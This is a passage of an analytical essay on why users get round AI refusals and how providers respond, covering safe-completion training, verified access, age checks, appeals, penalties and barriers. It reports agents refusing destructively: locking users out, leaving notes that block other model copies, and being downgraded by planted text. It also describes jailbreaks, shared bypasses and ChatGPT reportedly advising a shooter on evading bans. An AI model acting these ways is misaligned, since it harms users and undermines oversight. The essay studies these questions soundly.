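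A negative D could have a cause other than legitimacy. Once the company allows adult fiction, fewer people learn to jailbreak to write it, so attempts against the remaining ban may fall even if nobody's opinion of the company has improved. Separating new users from experienced jailbreakers would help, because if legitimacy matters, people who already know how to jailbreak should also make fewer attempts.

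AI Dungeon would have suited this test because Latitude loosened its general filter but kept the ban on sexual content involving children. However, Latitude also promised never to flag private stories or let staff review them, which ruled out the most obvious way to count attempts to get around the restrictions. It could still count anonymously and automatically how often the AI reaches its limits, though the AI, rather than the player, would cause some of those cases.

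## Refusing less and offering a permitted route

A company that has good reasons to keep a restriction can still give users less reason to get round it by answering the safe part of a request, explaining the rule, letting verified people through, or correcting its own mistakes. In the formula from the first section, most of these measures raise *a*, the value of the best permitted alternative, so they should work best when the permitted route gives users what they wanted. AI companies have published access rules and figures on how safe and helpful the new answers are, but very little on whether users then stop trying to get round refusals.

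### Answering the safe part

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of this approach failing. When OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same details about igniting a firework composition, it answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded more suspiciously.

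Safe-completion, the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, trains a model based on the safety of its answer instead of the request. In the first stage of training, researchers give a model a prompt and the written safety policy for that subject, with instructions to consult the policy before replying. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without usable instructions, or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then train on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

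In the second stage, the model practises on more prompts and earns a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. An answer can count as helpful if it does the task, or if it offers useful alternatives and a clear reason for declining. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the guidance. But an answer that slightly violates the safety rules, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, would get 0.63. Multiplying the scores therefore rules out serious violations but can favor a small one that is useful enough.

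Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT use and used AI graders to evaluate the answers. They compared o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differ in many ways, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers then judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

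| Comparison | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental pair, AI graders | Better on ambiguous requests, similar on others | Slightly better on harmless and ambiguous requests, more than 1 point better (on a scale of 1 to 4) on malicious ones |
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3, AI graders | 9 percentage points better on ambiguous requests, 10 on malicious ones | Better on all requests |
| Experimental pair, human reviewers | 90% of answers safe, against 87% | More helpful in 53% of pairs, less in 30% |
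| GPT-5 Thinking against o3, human reviewers | 90% of answers safe, against 85% | More helpful in 56% of pairs, less in 32% |

Much of the large gain on malicious requests comes from the grading scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3. A refusal with suggestions therefore counts as much more helpful, even though the user still hasn't got what he asked for and may be just as keen to try again. The gains on harmless and ambiguous requests matter more for circumvention, and they were small in the cleaner comparison.

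The method also seems to make failures milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The experimental model did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests about illicit behavior, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. Minor failures are roughly what one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

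The general answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment didn't disclose what they left out, but GPT-5's published reply to the firework question specified which details it was withholding. It also pointed to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. That might be enough for a licensed technician to continue the job.

A general answer can satisfy a student who is curious about explosives, but it leaves b, the value of the blocked output, unchanged for someone who needs the exact figures it omits. That person is like the BitTorrent households whose free television channels lacked most of the titles they wanted.

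Not all later research tries to reduce refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to keep a model refusing the same requests while steering its wording toward explanations and constructive alternatives. This should irritate people less than a bare refusal, but it gives them less than a partial answer would. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with earlier OpenAI models doesn't show how much safe-completion contributed to its improvements, because the models differ in many other ways.

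### Publishing the rules and giving reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why. OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Both treat an unhelpful answer as a drawback to weigh against the risk of harm, rather than as automatically safe. A user whose harmless request is refused can therefore cite the company's own principles when she complains.

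But she can't always check the detailed rule. OpenAI trains and grades its models with a separate written policy for each kind of sensitive content, and Yuan and colleagues call the one they withheld from their human reviewers "internal". They do describe an important change to the policy on illicit behavior. The test used to be whether the user seemed to be seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. A model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should decline to give even general information if the user says he intends to hurt someone.

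Most people would probably find the new rule easier to accept, because it explains why the novelist's question about car theft gets an overview while a request for step-by-step instructions does not. Few users read research papers, so putting a short version of the rule in the refusal would reach many more of them. The studies of refusal wording suggest that this would at least help users understand what happened.

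There is less reason to expect an explanation to stop users from circumventing a restriction. The piracy counterpart is an educational message, and the one Whitman and her colleagues tested had no noticeable effect on people's intentions. The convenient legal offers that reduced piracy gave people access to the shows, whereas an explanation leaves the output as unavailable as before. It mainly affects m, the felt obligation to respect the rule, which matters most for users who don't want the output very badly.

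Giving reasons can also help attackers, because a refusal that identifies the exact detail that caused it saves them the same rounds of guessing that it saves an honest user. A company can limit this by giving less detail where the stakes are higher. It could tell the novelist that a scene was too gory, for example, but tell someone asking about pathogens only that the subject is restricted. Biologists would then get the least informative refusals, though they already get more mistaken ones than most users.

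### Access for verified professionals

Security specialists have a strong claim to an exception because looking for a flaw to fix is much like looking for one to exploit. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a program for them in February. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard model. It can also help analyze compiled software without the source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

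Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from the leading models in August, when OpenAI released a more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber and split its Daybreak program for defenders into two tiers. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra and first gave only a small group full access to its hacking abilities. The group included the US government and some companies already in the trusted access program. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organizations but planned to let more people in through Daybreak once it was confident in the model's settings.

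Anthropic publishes more detail about who qualifies. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, which the company introduced in October 2026 to replace a single level.

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | No default limit | Two days |
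| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems and the tools for them | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small security-testing firm without the usual industry credentials can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, and supplies a recent contract, report or client reference. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. It also warns members that some of their requests may still be blocked by mistake.

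It is hard to judge uptake from either company's figures. OpenAI said in April that it planned to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and Anthropic gives no total, though it blames delays in Red Team reviews on high demand. Many professionals evidently think the permitted route is worth the paperwork, but it is unknown how many of them would otherwise have tried to get round the filter.

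Of all the measures, this one comes closest to putting a film on iTunes, because approved users get the output itself. Unlike iTunes customers, though, applicants have to explain why they want access and wait two weeks for an answer. The program also leaves out many people with legitimate reasons. It isn't available on Claude's free plan, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out digital IDs and temporary paper ones. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may turn down organizations because of the legal environment they operate in, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

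The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help biologists. A school biology teacher probably wouldn't qualify for Anthropic's separate access for life-science organizations, so they would have to rely on the company improving the filter for everyone.

Verification can even make things worse for honest people who fail the checks. Suppose 10,000 people want help with security work and 100 of them mean harm. If the checks approve 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the harmful ones, the approved group contains 7,920 honest people and 5 harmful ones, so the company can safely relax its filter for them. That leaves 1,980 honest people and 95 harmful ones unapproved. The share who mean harm has risen from 1% to nearly 5%, which gives the company a reason to be stricter with everyone in that group, even though more than 95% of them are harmless.

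Approved accounts are also worth stealing, since they come with looser rules. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and short-lived access keys, and plans to tighten both requirements on December 15, 2026. OpenAI's enterprise terms make most customers cover third parties' claims, without the usual limits on liability, if someone misuses their access. A large bank can accept that risk more easily than a two-person security firm.

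### Age checks and adult settings

For the novelist, the equivalent of a professional program would be a setting that lets adults write adult fiction. OpenAI came close to offering one for erotica, which verified adults were supposed to get in December 2025, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*. When people criticized the plan that October, chief executive Sam Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

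OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no release date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

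The age checks went ahead without it. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved anyone it estimates to be under 18 to a more restricted version of ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The system considers the topics a person discusses, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and the age of the account. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) reports that it can override the birth date the user gave. The teen version cuts back on violent, gory, sexual and romantic role-play. Adults misjudged as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an ID.

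So far, proving her age only returns an adult to the ordinary restrictions. The check can also create new over-refusals. A teacher who discusses homework every evening might look like a student, and ChatGPT would then restrict fiction that it allows other adults to write.

Claude has no version for minors. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company disables accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 and restores them if the owner passes an age check. Yoti, the outside firm that runs the check, can estimate age from a selfie without an ID. It deletes the images afterwards and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. Passing doesn't unlock additional content.

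Even if a company did offer an adult setting, the check would put some people off. The value of a permitted route that requires verification is roughly

a = q·v + (1 − q)·a₀ − k

Here q is the chance of passing the check, v is the value of what it unlocks, a₀ is the value of the alternative available without passing, and k is the burden of the check in effort, delay and lost privacy. In the first section's example, the novelist's scene was worth 10 to her, a toned-down version was worth 3, and trying to get round the refusal was worth 4. If she has a 90% chance of passing and the burden is 1, the permitted route is worth 8.3, so she takes it. If she hates handing over her passport so much that the burden is 6, the permitted route is worth only 3.3, so she tries to get round the refusal by rewording the prompt.

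Some people do seem to feel that way. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter on the prospect of ID checks for Claude: "I'll simply cancel and use an open model." Another objected that an ID would give Anthropic a name and address it couldn't work out from the conversations. That worry doesn't apply to the Yoti check, but it has more basis for Anthropic's separate identity checks, where an outside firm, Persona, holds the documents but Anthropic can look at the records. These few commenters probably care about privacy more than most people, and those who say they will cancel may not do it.

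OpenAI's reversal also resembles a studio's announcing a film and then withdrawing it. People who wanted erotica from ChatGPT have had more than a year since the announcement to find another service or learn a workaround. If they behave like the viewers NBC lost when it left iTunes, some won't return even if the feature arrives.

### Correcting a wrong refusal

Arguing with a model often fails to overturn a refusal, and for good reason. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) notes that developers train models to hold firm against even compelling objections, because a jailbreaker could make the same ones. An honest user therefore needs someone outside the conversation to review the decision.

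Providers mostly offer such reviews for action against accounts. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it "may notify" users of enforcement action and "may reassess" after an appeal, so it doesn't promise either. Its list of enforcement actions includes warnings and account restrictions but not a model's refusal to answer. Anthropic lets people appeal a ban through a form and contest a warning by email, but says replies are slower than usual.

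The clearest example of an appeal against a single blocked request is in Anthropic's program for security professionals. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic's email to a new member, links to a form for reporting a mistaken block. It says staff will review the specific case and use the feedback to improve the safeguards. Only people who have already passed a review can use the form. The novelist and the biology teacher are more likely to need an appeal, but they have no equivalent right.

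Account appeals give some idea of how a wider system might work. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. About 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal (398,000), and about 11% of the appeals succeeded (42,000). The success rate in the previous six months was 3.3%, according to Anthropic figures cited by the campaign site No AI Lockout. The rise could mean that reviewers became more careful or that the company banned more people by mistake.

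The Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union a right to contest online platforms' moderation decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged. Many of those cases involved a single post rather than a whole account, so Anthropic's lower rate doesn't prove that its reviews are worse. These rates also don't measure how many of the original decisions were wrong, because most people never appeal.

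Appealing can itself be burdensome. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in July 2026 so that it could ask some people with flagged accounts for a passport or driver's license and a selfie as part of an appeal. Few people would submit these over one paragraph of a story.

Slowness is a bigger problem for appeals against ordinary refusals. Resending a prompt takes seconds and often works, so an appeal that takes two days is much less convenient. Appeals may still reduce circumvention indirectly if the company uses them to fix the filter. Like music without copy protection, a better filter helps even people who would never have filled in a form.

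Tyler found that people value a hearing whatever its outcome, so a provider could add a quick button labeled "this was a mistake" and reply once a person has reviewed the case. But a company that invites complaints and then ignores them, as Google seemed to do with the AI Studio users, could easily do more damage than one with no appeals.

### Refusing without acting against the user

A refusal has higher stakes when the model is an agent that can change files and accounts. In a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, hadad argues that an agent that won't continue should stop and say so, and should not act against its user. In hadad's view, the company may ban an account or, in severe cases, notify the authorities, but the agent shouldn't make that decision. hadad allows a possible exception for very extreme cases.

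The post gives three examples of what it calls destructive refusals. In the first, an agent locks someone out of their own system. In the second, an agent leaves notes that prevent other copies of the model from finishing the task. In the third, an attacker plants hacking-related text, which triggers safeguards that switch the user to a weaker model that is easier to attack.

hadad's most convincing argument is about security. Outsiders can often control what an agent reads, so an attacker who wants to shut down a business could plant a file that makes its owner look like a criminal and let the agent do the rest. Real criminals, meanwhile, can run their agents in isolated systems where locking things does no damage. The burden would therefore fall almost entirely on legitimate users. hadad imagines an agent that mistakes routine maintenance at a hospital for an attack and locks the medical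 records while doctors are treating patients.

Another argument is that developers train refusals like any other behavior, so a model that learns to sabotage its user when it disapproves may do the same in situations nobody intended. This is plausible, but the post doesn't test it. Its main real-world example is a startup where an agent locked someone out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours.

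How an agent enforces a rule affects whom users trust, and therefore whether they want to circumvent restrictions. A user whose agent stops and explains itself loses some time, but one whose agent locks her out of her own files has a good reason to want an unrestricted model, even if she accepts the rule. hadad expects business customers to react this way and move to less careful companies, even ones with weaker models.

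A weaker model's answer to a student's blocked biology question is better than no answer, so stopping isn't always the best choice. But when an agent works overnight, there may be nobody to read the notice that the model has changed. For such tasks, the company could let users choose in advance whether a blocked step pauses the work or passes to another model. The default could be to pause wherever an attacker might have planted the text that triggered the block.

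## Penalties, technical barriers and choosing a response

Some people will still try to get round a restriction after a company has narrowed it, explained it and offered a permitted route. The company can deter them with the threat of a penalty or use technical barriers to make the attempt harder. A penalty deters only people who know about it and expect to face it, while a barrier can also stop people who don't fear the penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on the penalties they impose, but the figures don't show whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

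### Warnings, bans and referrals to police

OpenAI's rules allow it to act against attempts to circumvent its safeguards, and its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how it enforces those rules. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts and conversations, and trained staff read the flagged material in context. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. For lesser violations, OpenAI can send a warning or limit access, and it considers repeat violations.

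It isn't clear whether penalties for circumvention apply to rewording a prompt. A novelist who adds that her stabbing scene is for a thriller is arguably trying to get past a safeguard, but Anthropic's help page recommends doing much the same thing. Users will find it hard to take a threat of punishment seriously if they can't tell what it covers.

OpenAI uses police referrals for a different problem, conversations that suggest an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). In one case, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, and police in Brazil then arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or how the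 total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report in early 2027 but, as Rijo points out, hasn't committed to including any particular figures.

OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. The company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These measures give people who jailbreak chatbots for fun little reason to expect police involvement.

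Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and nearly eight times as many in the first half of 2026. These totals don't show how much of the increase came from jailbreaking, because they combine bans made for different reasons. The reasons listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated policy violations, opening an account from an unsupported country, and other breaches of its terms. Very few of the bans led to an appeal, which would make sense if many of the accounts were disposable.

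### The chance and cost of getting caught

These figures don't show how often circumvention leads to a penalty, because they don't include the number of attempts. The chance of a penalty clearly varies with the offense. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and about 84% of them came from software that matched uploads against known abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same months. Software can recognize a known image almost automatically, but a person has to judge what a conversation means. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who couldn't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

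Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban. The chance of at least one ban after n attempts is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or about 5% after five attempts and 40% after 50. A hobbyist who keeps going has a fair chance of losing an account eventually. But each attempt looks safe when he makes it, and every uneventful one gives him another reason to think that nothing will happen. Deterrence research suggests that the perceived certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, so a low risk that builds up slowly is probably a poor deterrent.

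A ban also harms some people much more than others. A security firm that has built its work around a paid account has a lot to lose, while someone using a free account can try to open another. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the attacker in the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that lawsuits claim OpenAI's global affairs team overruled advice to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Chief executive Sam Altman later apologized for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

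Even if a ban doesn't deter someone, it can stop them by removing their access to the model, but only if they can't get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that malicious users rarely stick to one platform and sometimes use several AI models for different parts of an operation.

Warnings may be a better use of resources. Unlike an anti-piracy poster, a warning about something a user has just done shows her that it was noticed, so it should raise her estimate of the risk. A company could test this by comparing accounts that only just qualified for a warning with accounts that narrowly missed one. If the warned accounts made fewer circumvention attempts over the next month, and their users hadn't merely moved to new accounts, the warnings probably worked.

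Mistaken penalties can have the opposite effect. In October 2026, OpenAI warned or banned some people for "cyber abuse" after they used its coding agent, Codex, to reverse-engineer the software in their own devices. One had been studying Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks mostly accidental and said a fix was coming, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). By then some researchers were moving to models that run on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot warn or ban them.

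### Researchers who test models in good faith

Penalties also deter people whom companies should want to attract. Researchers studying how a model fails often have to make it produce something it should refuse, usually by jailbreaking it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that most leading developers' terms prohibited such work. It reports that public-interest researchers had their accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended without warning or explanation an artist who was investigating whether its pictures plagiarized existing work. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

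According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of suspension leads some researchers to study milder attacks than the ones that worry them, or to share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from their own experience and that of colleagues, so it leaves out the people who were deterred most, those who gave up before starting. A researcher may need the same account for several other projects, so F, the size of the penalty, is much larger for her than for a criminal who expects to lose accounts and has spares.

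Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. The company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. They argue that the company alone shouldn't decide who acted in good faith.

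They argue that this wouldn't help malicious users, because the protection depends on obeying the law and the reporting rules, and somebody would check that afterwards. The argument works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A court can examine what a person did after the fact, but a company has to decide whether to leave an account open at a time when a careful attacker and a careful researcher may look alike. Having a university vouch for the researcher would solve much of that problem, but it would exclude independent testers like the artist.

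More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI had already extended its legal protection to academic safety research after seeing a draft of it. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which connects businesses with outside security testers, launched a standard agreement for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to make limited exceptions to their terms, and to support researchers if a third party pursues them. CyberScoop notes that these companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile to show they have adopted it. The agreement is voluntary and covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls.

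### How barriers work

A technical barrier raises c, the effort of an attempt, and lowers s, its chance of success. It can work without changing the expected penalty, just as a locked door can keep out a burglar who isn't afraid of the police.

Current barriers stop most attempts (Anthropic's first misuse classifiers blocked 95%), but people can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, a person would have about an even chance of getting through within 14 attempts. At 1%, that would take 69 attempts.

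Real attempts to get past a barrier aren't independent. A classifier may block the same text every time, so resending it is useless, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure. A block rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how long the barrier will hold against one determined person.

Stronger barriers can also make penalties more likely, even if the company's rules get no harsher, because each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice the user. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban, someone who needs 14 attempts has a 13% chance of losing the account along the way, and someone who needs 69 has a 50% chance.

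For the most capable models, a single bypass can have large consequences even if nearly every other attempt is blocked. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes how a jailbreak of a newly released Anthropic model led the US government to impose export controls in June 2026. Anthropic then shut down access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5.

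Barriers also drive away some legitimate users. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that cybersecurity researchers were leaving restricted American models for open-source alternatives, some of them Chinese.

### Removing dangerous training data

A company that publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, can't rely on a separate classifier, because users can leave it out. It can't ban anyone either, but it can still make the model worse at the dangerous task before releasing it.

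The Beijing company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and later training exercises, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Moonshot made the cuts before publishing the weights, as *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. The timing matters because a developer can't recall the weights or update their safeguards once people have copies.

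Moonshot had good reason not to depend on refusals alone. American and British government agencies had found that the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The model's failure rate on Moonshot's test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still did better than its predecessor. Much of hacking is ordinary programming used for a bad end, so a model that keeps its coding skills will probably keep much of its hacking ability. Removing training data might achieve more in subjects where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge. Someone with the removed material and enough computing power could also try to train it back in.

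This kind of barrier is unlikely to provoke much resentment. When the model can't do something, users have no refusal to argue with, and visitors to Chatbot Arena minded less when a model was unable to help than when it disapproved of the request. But leaving the knowledge out affects defenders and criminals equally. A company can offer a verified security tester a looser filter, but it can't provide access to knowledge that the model never acquired.

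### Why consent can't protect against grave harm

Legitimacy raises m, the felt obligation to respect a rule. Someone planning a mass killing has already set aside the law and ordinary morality, so a chatbot company's well-explained policy is unlikely to stop him. A permitted route won't satisfy him, since no safe answer gives him what he wants. The threat of a ban is trivial compared with the penalties he is prepared to risk.

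Suppose a million people could ask a model for help with a dangerous pathogen, and ten of them would use that help to kill. If 99.9% of the million respect the rule against it, 1,000 people don't, and the ten are almost certainly among them. Explaining the rule better might shrink that group to 500 without removing any of the ten. Only a barrier that stops people who are unwilling to comply can protect the public from those ten, whatever everyone else thinks of the barrier.

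### A procedure for one restriction

A company that wants to know why people circumvent a particular restriction, and what to do about it, could take these six steps:

1. Estimate the attempts. Count how many users try again after a refusal, including in new conversations, and subtract the repeats that would have happened anyway. The rate at which similar users resend a prompt after getting an answer gives a baseline. Estimate separately how many people leave for another model.
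2. Sort the motives. Read a random sample of attempts, with privacy protections, and give more weight to what people did than to what they said. Someone who happily takes a permitted route wanted the output, whereas someone who loses interest as soon as a jailbreak works probably wanted the challenge.
3. Measure wrongful refusals. Ask people who know the subject to check a random sample of refused requests. They should judge whether the policy allowed each request and, separately, whether a sensible policy would have. Break the results down by subject, so that a low average doesn't hide a group such as biology teachers.
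4. Rate the harm if a bypass succeeds. Consider who would suffer, how badly, and whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. The typical user is a poor guide here, because one rare user may do nearly all the damage.
5. Choose the response that fits the main motives and the possible harm.
6. Measure again, preferably against a group of users for whom nothing changed. Count harmful answers as well as attempts, because one can rise while the other falls.

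The table gives a starting point for the fifth step. Several rows may apply to the same restriction.

| What the company finds | If a bypass does little harm | If a bypass could do grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts follow wrongful refusals | Narrow the filter | Make the filter more accurate without letting more harmful requests through |
| Many users need the output for legitimate work | Allow it | Offer verified access |
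| Many users object to the rule itself | Reconsider the rule | Explain the rule and keep the barrier |
| Many users enjoy the challenge | Mostly leave them alone | Pay them to report bypasses, then fix the flaws |
| Some users intend harm | Warn or ban them | Use barriers, monitoring and bans, and call the police if someone is in danger |

In the case of the novelist's stabbing scene, nearly everything the company might find would be a reason to narrow the filter or allow the scene. But even strong evidence that most users find the rule on pathogens unfair would not justify removing that barrier.

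### A worked example

The invented filter from the discussion of misplaced refusals receives a million requests and refuses 4,995 harmless ones and 950 harmful ones. Suppose each request comes from a different user, and 20% of those whose harmless requests were refused try again, compared with 60% of those whose harmful requests were refused, who are more determined. The company then improves the filter so that it wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, while catching as many harmful ones as before.

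| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 4,995 | 999 |
| Harmful requests refused | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless users who try again | 999 | 200 |
| Harmful users who try again | 570 | 570 |
| Total attempts | 1,569 | 770 |
| Share of attempts that are harmful | 36% | 74% |

Fairer rules could halve the total number of circumvention attempts without reducing the number of harmful ones. If the users making harmful attempts succeed as often as before, the public is no safer.

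The change still makes monitoring easier. If staff reviewed 500 randomly chosen attempts, they would find about 182 harmful ones before the change and 370 after it. Penalties also become easier to justify. If a company suspended everyone who tried again, 64% of those suspended would be harmless users before the change and 26% after it. That is still far too high for an automatic ban, but it might be acceptable for a polite warning.

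### When the result changes

The size of the improvement depends on the number of harmful requests and how persistent each group is. Each row below changes only one assumption in the example.

| Assumption | Attempts before | Attempts after | Harmful share before | Harmful share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,569 | 770 | 36% | 74% |
| Only 5% of harmless users try again | 820 | 620 | 70% | 92% |
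| Only 20% of harmful users try again | 1,189 | 390 | 16% | 49% |
| Harmful requests are ten times rarer | 1,057 | 257 | 5% | 22% |

If harmless users usually accept a refusal, reducing wrongful refusals lowers total attempts by only about a quarter. If harmful requests are very rare, attempts fall by three quarters, but most of the remaining ones still come from harmless users. Where harmful requests are that rare, a company shouldn't treat a second try as evidence of bad intent, however good its filter is.

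The outcome can also be worse if the improved filter misses more harmful requests. Suppose it catches 90% of them instead of 95%. It now lets through 100 harmful requests at the first try, up from 50, and blocks 900, which lead to 540 further attempts. If one in ten of those attempts works, harmful users get 154 answers, compared with 107 before. Recorded attempts would fall to 740, even lower than in the original example, but harmful answers would rise by 44%.

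If people share bypasses freely, harmless and harmful users are not the separate groups the example has assumed so far. A frustrated biology teacher who finds a way past the filter and posts it online also helps any reader with worse intentions.

Suppose a harmful user's attempt works 30% of the time when a shared bypass is in circulation and 5% of the time when there isn't one. Before the improvement, frustrated users keep a working bypass in circulation 80% of the time. Afterwards fewer people are looking for one, and the figure drops to 40%. The average success rate for harmful users is then

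before: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

after: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

With 570 harmful attempts in both periods, successes fall from about 143 to 86. Some harmful users might also stop trying once there is no ready-made bypass to copy, because they would be less likely to succeed. In this version, treating harmless users better does protect the public, even though it doesn't make anyone less willing to do harm.

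If hobbyists write most of the shared bypasses, however, correcting wrongful refusals would barely affect the supply. Inie and colleagues' interviews with early jailbreakers suggest that this is at least partly true, since people published ways to make new models fail within hours of a release. A company could check by tracing a popular bypass back to the first accounts that used it on its service. If the service had refused several harmless requests from those accounts shortly before, a more accurate filter should help. If their first requests used the bypass, paying hobbyists to report such flaws privately is probably a better use of money.
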